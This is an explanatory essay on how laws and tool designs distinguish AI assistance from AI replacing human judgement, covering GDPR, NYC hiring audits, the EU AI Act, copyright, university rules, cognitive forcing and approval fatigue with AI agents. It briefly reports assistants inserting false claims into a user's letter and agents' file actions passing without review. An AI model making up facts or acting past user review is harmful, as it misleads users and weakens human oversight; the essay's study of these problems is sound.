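Shen and Tamkin's trials showed that even a complete ban on AI is hard to enforce. Many laws and professional rules are harder still to enforce because they allow AI to assist with a decision or a piece of work, but add duties or withhold rights once it replaces the person. Most of these laws concern decisions about someone else, such as a job applicant ranked by an employer's software, while copyright and university rules concern a person's own work.

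### What makes a decision human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. It largely prohibits these decisions, with exceptions for cases such as explicit consent, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *UK data reforms unpacked*. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click once to approve a decision, even though the software then hasn't literally made it alone. They require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and they warn companies against "fabricating human involvement".

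In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have lost her right to an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made the decision.

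Under the judgment, the score's influence matters more than who signs the refusal letter. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But frequent agreement with the score can't prove that nobody used their own judgement, since careful loan officers would also usually agree with an accurate score. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

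The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now make more solely automated decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention.

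The meaning of "meaningful" human involvement is still partly unsettled. The UK regulator published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and a minister can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count. In *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI, which helps London councils with technology, advises that a review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. It also points out that human review is one of the duties in data protection law and determines whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply. A council that adds a reviewer may therefore be protecting residents, reducing its own obligations, or both.

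California has the most detailed test. Its privacy regulations cover technology used to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" in significant decisions about people, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must then notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. The regulations don't apply if a human is involved in the decision, but as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) sets out, the reviewer has to meet three conditions:

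- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A company can prove that a reviewer has training and authority with a certificate and a job description, but proving that she analysed anything is much harder. Suppose a recruiter has 90 seconds to confirm each rejection that the software proposes, and the company's records show her name beside every one. If she confirms them without analysing them, the decisions are probably automated under all of these tests, but an applicant would have to find out that she did so. Her own account might not be reliable either, because people can believe they have checked something properly when they haven't.

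An earlier draft of California's rule also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Under that draft, the recruiter's conduct would have mattered less, since the software clearly facilitates her decisions whether or not she analyses them. The state's regulator narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review now point out that businesses with enough human involvement can avoid the burden of complying.

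### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how this incentive can work. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

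The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. The city had first proposed requiring audits for most such tools, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

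The test about weight is particularly easy to get around. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and work experience 30%. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer then combines the interview and experience into a single "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the score no longer has the most weight. The tool may now be exempt under the wording of the rules, although no applicant's total has changed. A regulator might reject this change if it found out about it.

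*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the largest early study of whether employers were following the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The searches and follow-up emails turned up audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who fail to. Of the 26 employers who replied when the team contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

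Some employers had probably complied without the students seeing it, since they may email the notice after someone applies. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. But Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found little more when they later looked for every audit published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

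Employers had an incentive to conclude they were exempt. The law doesn't forbid biased tools, but publishing evidence of bias could help someone sue under other laws. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of 386 published comparisons between groups showed a group selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, a common warning sign of discrimination. Auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test.

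Enforcement did little to change these incentives. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

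Even a perfect review of those 32 companies couldn't have shown whether employers without audits had been right to exempt themselves, which is the main difficulty. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were all employers whose audits other people had already found.

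*Null Compliance* recommends that the rules cover any system that turns data about applicants into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would include some tools that recruiters barely look at, and employers would have to pay for audits of little value. But an employer would no longer gain anything by describing its software as an assistant.

### When adding a reviewer changes nothing

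The EU's AI Act comes close to that proposal. It classifies AI systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or assessing credit. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the results. The Act requires human oversight for systems in that category.

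Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which includes interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. But the article sets no standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch. Meta's auditors confirmed that the feed option required by the Digital Services Act existed. An inspector could likewise confirm that a stop button and a warning about automation bias exist without learning whether either makes any difference.

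The article's duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, so nobody can yet judge its results. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, so some hiring tools could remain exempt for years.

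The exemptions also distinguish assistance from replacement. Under Article 6, a system for one of the listed purposes isn't high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work that a person has already completed, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment. In the Commission's draft examples, software that finds the relevant law for an official handling a benefits claim may be exempt, but software that recommends an outcome isn't. A tool that makes a completed text clearer may also be exempt, but not one that returns a substantially different solution.

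Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemptions, as employers do in New York, but the EU has two safeguards that New York lacks. First, systems that profile people can't use the exemptions, and this would include most software that predicts how well an applicant will perform. Second, a provider that exempts its system must document its reasoning and register the system. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that the Commission tried to drop the registration requirement, but lawmakers kept it. Authorities should therefore know which providers have exempted themselves and can ask why, even if they can't immediately tell which exemptions are justified.

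Human involvement can still exempt a tool from some of the Act's disclosure rules, which matter more in everyday life and have applied since August 2, 2026. Customers must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for tools that only assist a human representative who delivers the final answer. The clerk with 90 seconds to approve each AI-drafted reply might well count as that representative, even though she has no time to check the replies, and customers might then never learn that AI wrote them.

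A similar exception applies to AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Decoder reported that the labelling duty apparently covers only text that no human has reviewed or edited, which would limit its effect. The Commission has since published guidelines, and Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) concludes that several of their tests depend on whether someone exercised real control. A publisher that wants to omit the label therefore has a reason to claim that an editor exercised that control.

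### An author's share of a finished work

Copyright law separates assistance from replacement to decide whether a person created enough of a work to own it. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* that using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect copyright, but that material in which AI stands in for human creativity gets no protection. It also concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the result to qualify for protection.

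One of the Office's examples is a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, wearing glasses, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The AI system determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand that wasn't in the prompt. Writing more prompts doesn't necessarily secure copyright. The artist Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to produce the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and the Office still refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts. Allen challenged the refusal in court.

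Allen would probably score highly on a measure of planning decisions, because he knew what he wanted and rejected hundreds of attempts. But copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, which depends more on execution decisions. A person can therefore direct an AI tool closely and still have no copyright in what it makes. No single record of who was "in charge" would satisfy every rule, because different rules apply to different kinds of decisions.

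The Office also depends heavily on what applicants disclose. It registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* before learning from the artist's social media posts that the pictures came from an image generator. Without those posts, the Office might never have known. In 2023 it limited the registration to the artist's own text and arrangement of words and pictures. Applicants must now disclose more than trivial amounts of AI-generated material, so those who do may end up with less protection than those who don't.

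The main appeal ruling so far on AI and copyright didn't settle how much a person must contribute to count as an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture and claimed no authorship for himself in his copyright application, so the federal appeals court in Washington didn't have to decide that question. It ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

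Separating the contributions was fairly easy in the comic book because the artist wrote the words and the software drew the pictures. It would be much harder in an essay whose sentences the author and an assistant had both revised several times. Even an honest applicant might list the contributions incorrectly, given how often people in the study by Zindulka and colleagues claimed the AI's ideas as their own a week later.

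### Permitted help at university

A university wants to know what a student has learned, so its rules often distinguish kinds of help. A course might allow AI to suggest topics or correct grammar but not to write the argument. The AI Assessment Scale, which Perkins, Furze and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives teachers a choice of five levels, from no AI to unrestricted use. A teacher might choose the level that allows AI for ideas and outlines and expect students to write the final text themselves.

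Students can find such levels hard to apply even if they want to comply. If a student asks for a clearer version of a paragraph, the assistant may also repair a gap in her reasoning. She then receives part of the argument when she asked only for editing, just as a request for a more professional tone led to a false claim in a job letter. Corbin, Dawson and colleagues spoke to university staff and students for a 2025 paper whose title begins *'Where's the line? It's an absurd line'*, and found that both groups had trouble saying where acceptable use ended.

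Even software that detected AI-written text without error wouldn't solve this, because it would identify who chose the words, and the teacher wants to know who did the thinking. A student who gets her whole argument from a chatbot and writes it up in her own words would pass, while one who works out the argument alone and has AI polish every sentence would fail.

In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue that telling students what they may do with AI isn't enough, because teachers can't check whether they comply. They recommend changing the assessment itself, for instance by having students discuss their work in person or do part of it under supervision. A teacher can then see what a student can do without having to reconstruct how the student wrote an essay. This takes more staff time, and it works only when the purpose is to assess a person's ability, so it wouldn't help the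 Copyright Office determine who created a picture.

### Why fixing one problem exposes another

In all of these settings, the finished result doesn't show how someone produced it. An inspector therefore needs information about the process, which usually comes from someone with an interest in the answer. Employers avoid an audit if their software only assists, artists gain copyright if they contributed enough, and students get marks if the work counts as their own.

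A rule that requires a human reviewer, instead of relying on what the organisation claims, is still hard to enforce because the organisation chooses the reviewer, sets her workload and can usually satisfy the paperwork whether or not she influences anything. If the law then requires real analysis, somebody has to decide how much of the process that analysis must cover.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. Software rejects 800 of them, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200 applications and chooses all five hires. The software has still made 800 of the 995 rejections, or about 80%. If a regulator treats the whole process as human, those 800 applicants lose protection, and if it treats the whole process as automated, it ignores the recruiter's work. Assessing each stage separately would be more accurate, but it would also let a company divide its software into small steps and claim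 that each one only assists. The Commission's draft tries to prevent this by treating AI systems, including agents that work together, as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision.

### What such rules can still achieve

A law can be useful even if some violations go undetected. Many organisations try to comply once they know what the law requires, and California's three conditions would help them decide whom to appoint as a reviewer and how much time to allow for the review. Rules also give people grounds to complain. The woman in the SCHUFA case couldn't have known from being refused a loan how much the score mattered, but the courts could establish it.

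Local Law 144 may also have had some effect. One employer told the *Null Compliance* team that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law may be most valuable for making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. They caution that using fewer automated tools wouldn't necessarily reduce discrimination, since human recruiters can be biased too.

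Green's warning about false reassurance applies most strongly to rules that reward an organisation for adding a reviewer, because the easiest way to comply is to appoint someone who does very little. Rules based on a system's purpose seem better for decisions with serious consequences. They will burden some tools that only assist, but a company can't reduce its duties by exaggerating how much its staff contribute.

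### Records and tests of reviewers

These rules would be easier to enforce if organisations recorded how they reach decisions. New York's department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which would at least show inspectors what recruiters see on their screens. Automatic records could show more, although each kind can be misleading.

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
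|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | That the reviewer had too little time to check | She may leave the case open while doing something else |
| How often she changes the result | Whether she ever disagrees with the AI | An accurate tool gives her little to change |
| Her own judgement, recorded before she sees the AI's | Whether the AI's answer changed her mind | She may put little effort into a judgement she can revise |
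| Drafts and chat logs | Who proposed a claim or a change | People may do some of the work elsewhere |
| Cases with a known wrong answer | How many errors she catches | She may learn to recognise the test cases |

Test cases are the only evidence in the table that directly measures whether a reviewer catches errors. Airport security has used them for years: software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An employer could test a recruiter the same way by occasionally giving her a recommendation to reject a clearly qualified applicant. These applicants would be invented so that nobody loses a job. The employer would also have to count how often she overrules correct recommendations.

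Measuring a single reviewer this way would take time. If she handles 40 cases an hour and one in 100 is a test, she sees 20 test cases in 50 hours of work. If she catches ten of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. An employer could combine the results of many reviewers to check whether the arrangement works, though this would reveal little about any one of them. A regulator could then require a minimum standard, which neither Article 14 nor California's three conditions currently does.

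Testing could also show whether additional reviewers help. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. Two reviewers who each accepted 80% of false matches would both accept 64% of them if their mistakes were unrelated, and closer to 80% if they tended to make the same mistakes.

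Such monitoring gives an employer a record of every pause and click, which lets it watch its staff closely and might encourage them to look busy instead of thinking. It makes sense only where an organisation makes many similar decisions. Nobody will plant errors in the engineering graduate's application letter or inspect her chat history before she applies, so whether she keeps control of what the letter claims will depend on her and on the tool she uses.

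## Whether better design helps users keep track

A tool's design can make users more or less likely to check its work carefully. Designers can delay the AI's answer, tell users how much they have handed over, record who wrote what, explain how the tool works, or choose when to ask for approval. Each takes some of the user's time or effort, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

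### Answering before the AI does

An answer-first prompt makes a person commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. If the two differ, she has a reason to think again, which a fluent AI answer alone wouldn't give her. Researchers call this kind of interruption cognitive forcing.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, designed to make people think about the suggestion before accepting it, participants either answered before seeing it and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

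| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals the AI got wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. But forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI got three times as many meals right as wrong, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the ones it got right from about 72% to 67%. That estimate is rough, and the drop could be due to chance. But if the same rates held for an AI that was right 99% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly five points, and would make sense only where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

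The three forcing versions worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants rated these versions as more complex than the ordinary ones. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most from the forcing versions, but they trusted and liked them less than the ordinary ones.

A newer experiment showed a larger benefit but didn't test whether people catch errors. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball problem and another well-known puzzle. People without AI got 33% right, people with ChatGPT available from the start got 49%, and people who could try each puzzle alone before using ChatGPT got 67%. The last group sent about twice as many prompts as the second. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so consulting it more could only help. The same habit might have done harm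 with a chatbot that was often wrong.

Answering first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that working alone first improved people's critical thinking when they had enough time and impaired it when they were in a hurry. An answer-first prompt would probably make things worse for the clerk with 90 seconds per reply unless her employer also gave her more time. This supports the view that people's circumstances limit how much better design can help.

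Forcing can also fail for reasons other than time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking.

Long pieces of work have no single answer to give first, so Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked people questions about the AI's plan instead. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed in a particular step, and another asked what would happen if an important step failed or changed. People accepted fewer faulty drafts with the first prompt than with the second, but neither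 differed significantly from having no prompt.

Participants rated the second prompt as more helpful, although it did worse. Even the first prompt's advantage is doubtful. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who got the first prompt were less likely to give accurate feedback than people who got no prompt.

The engineering graduate could still use the idea by writing down what she wants to say about the missing certificate before she asks for a draft. But in the real chat about the underwater-robot job, the false claim came several requests later, when the user asked for a more professional tone. Few people would think to write down their qualifications again before asking for a change of tone.

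### Telling users what they have handed over

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a way to make people aware of their AI use. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. Most had an AI assistant during practice, and it gave a full solution only if they explicitly asked for one. After each problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. Others earned ten points for a right answer they found alone or with general guidance, but only one point if they asked for the full solution.

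| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, messages and points | 10% | 64% |

Together, the two groups with messages asked for fewer full answers than people without messages and scored five or six percentage points higher on the test. The evidence only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had predicted both effects and tested only for changes in that direction, and a test for changes in either direction would have narrowly missed the threshold. People who got the messages also did no better than people who had practised without AI.

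The messages seem to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with or without the messages. But after asking for one, people with the messages asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without them.

The messages did not significantly improve how accurately people predicted their test scores, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. So people can use AI differently without becoming better judges of what they know. If users fail to notice what they hand over to AI, this is fairly good news, because a tool can supply some of the missing information even if it can't train people to notice for themselves.

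People who got messages had to read them after every problem, but they reported less mental effort than people in the points group. The points mainly made people use the assistant less for all purposes, which did not improve their scores. The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. Many everyday assistants give full answers without an explicit request, and messages might work differently with them.

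For everyday use, the researchers suggest that an assistant add a note that it has solved five similar problems for the user that week, and offer practice on the step it has been doing. Such a note is more suitable for a student than for someone trying to finish a tax return.

### Recording who wrote what

Zindulka and colleagues found that a week later, people often misremembered which ideas had come from AI. They could instead consult a record, such as the one kept by HaLLMark, a system the paper mentions that stores a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Its designers aimed for accountability, ownership and compliance with outside rules. Unreliable memory is another good reason to keep a record, since a journal may ask authors to disclose AI use in a manuscript they wrote before the rule existed, and a court may ask a lawyer months later which parts of a filing AI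 generated.

People did worst when AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence. Software that only marked AI-generated text would leave that sentence unmarked, as if it were entirely their own. HaLLMark's prompt history should help, because the graduate could look back and see that the assistant had proposed opening with the sensor project. But it can't show that an idea came from another chatbot, or that she already had it before the assistant suggested it.

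Software can keep the record automatically with little effort from the graduate, but reading it takes more. After several rounds of revision, the history of one letter could be much longer than the letter. She might also not want an employer or teacher to see it. An accurate history would help her remember at the interview who proposed what, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true, so it might not help her find the false sentence before she sends the letter.

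### Teaching people how the tool works

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found signs that people supervise a tool less well when they understand it better. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Two in every five suggestions contained a planted spelling or grammar mistake.

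People who had watched the longer video made more language errors and accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters. The letters were about equally good across groups in relevance, flow and tone. The longer-video group also tended to find the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made this group trust it too much.

This is weak evidence that teaching does harm. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main experiment, 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained the difference in results, but with only 48 people they could easily have missed such an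 effect.

The content of the lesson probably matters. The longer video explained how the assistant generated and filtered text, which doesn't help anyone spot a verb in the wrong form. Rismani and colleagues also cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to use the controls. A driver who knows which situations the system handles badly knows when to be ready to brake. A similar warning, for example that asking for a more confident tone can change the facts, would help a writer more than an account of how language models work.

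### When the car checks the driver

Many cars with driver assistance monitor the driver. The car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. If a sensor detects no hand on the steering wheel, or a camera detects that the driver is looking away, the car reminds the driver to pay attention. If the driver ignores the reminder, the warnings usually get stronger, and the system may eventually switch itself off.

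These sensors measure signs of attention, and people can produce them without paying attention. A driver who learns how little movement the steering sensor requires can stop the reminder without looking up. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in the logs that control-room operators kept. A camera should be harder to get around, since looking at the road is part of the job, but it can't detect that the driver is thinking about something else.

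For the graduate's letter, the equivalent of nudging the wheel would be ticking a box that says "I have reviewed this". A better check would ask her what the letter says about her safety certificate. She could answer correctly only if she had read that sentence or already knew what it should say, and if she was relying on what she knew, she might still go back and compare. But being asked a question like this for every email would annoy her.

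### Why more approval requests can mean less checking

Agents that ask permission before each step rely on the user in a similar way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they also became less careful with AI agents over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under pressure.

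Designing software to learn from past approvals is risky. If a user has approved the same kind of action fifty times, the software might treat this as a sign of trust and stop requesting approval. But she may have approved most of those requests because she was tired.

Some people turn off approval requests altogether, as experienced Claude Code users often do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents working with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, agents' actions went through automatically, in some cases because users didn't want to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

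The number of harmful actions a user stops depends on how many the software shows her and how many of those she recognises:

share stopped = share shown to the user × share she recognises

Suppose an agent asks a user to approve every action, and she is so tired of the requests that she recognises and stops only 30% of the harmful ones. If the agent asks only about the riskiest actions, it might show her 80% of the harmful ones. She would then need to recognise 37.5% of those to stop as many as before. If getting fewer requests raised that rate to 75%, she would stop 60% of all harmful actions, twice as many as before.

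*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe because the reviewer tires. This result comes from a calculation rather than a study of real reviewers, so it doesn't show how many requests are too many. Companies have come to a similar view from experience. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity warned an American government consultation about this fatigue, and Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only the uncertain or higher-impact actions.

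These companies benefit from fewer interruptions, but the argument for fewer, better-placed checks is still strong. Its weak point is that the software has to select which actions the user checks. Software can often detect that an action will be hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a folder without a backup. It is much worse at detecting its own confident mistakes, and if it shows the user only 20% of the harmful actions, even a perfectly attentive user won't stop the other 80%.

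Some harm also can't be seen in any single request. Reading a folder of medical letters may be fine, and so may sending a summary to a colleague, but the two together could disclose a patient's illness. When asking for approval at the second step, the agent would have to tell the user what the summary contains and where that information came from. Showing the user a plan before the agent starts could help, although Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that people may approve a faulty plan too.

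*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes measures for reviewers, including moving them between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and choosing people who don't benefit from approving the result. An employer could adopt all of these, but someone using an agent at home has nobody to share the work with and always benefits from getting it done.

### Whether users will accept friction

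The commercial objection to most of these designs is that people prefer tools that take less effort to use. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people caught the AI's errors best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that adds such checks may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, whose customers won't notice the errors they missed.

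Shao and colleagues found that friction in chats, such as a misunderstanding, is often productive, meaning that it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. This finding seems to answer the objection. In their 2026 study, a third of the topics had both frequent friction and a high share of productive friction, and those topics contained 40.8% of the consequential and high-stakes tasks.

But this friction arose by accident. In 42% of cases a vague request and the AI's misreading of it made each other worse, and in another 38.6% the trouble started with the AI, such as when it made something up. Nobody would leave such faults in a product just so users could learn from correcting them. These users also had a visible problem to react to, whereas a deliberate check has to make someone doubt an answer that looks fine. The finding better supports the modest change of having assistants ask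 about vague requests instead of guessing. When users themselves asked questions to clear up a misunderstanding, the outcome was productive 67.1% of the time.

The objection is also weaker for checks that people rarely see. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Few people would abandon an assistant because it asked them to confirm a new claim about their qualifications, provided it didn't also ask about minor edits. Such a check would have to be on by default and stay on, since the feed controls on Facebook and Instagram achieved little when people had to keep finding them.

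ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have optional learning modes that emphasise guiding questions over finished answers. Bastani and colleagues' experiment suggests that such restrictions can prevent a loss of learning. But *Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that students get around the restrictions when an ordinary assistant is available. Students who turn on a learning mode have already decided to do the work themselves, and they can turn it off when a deadline is near.
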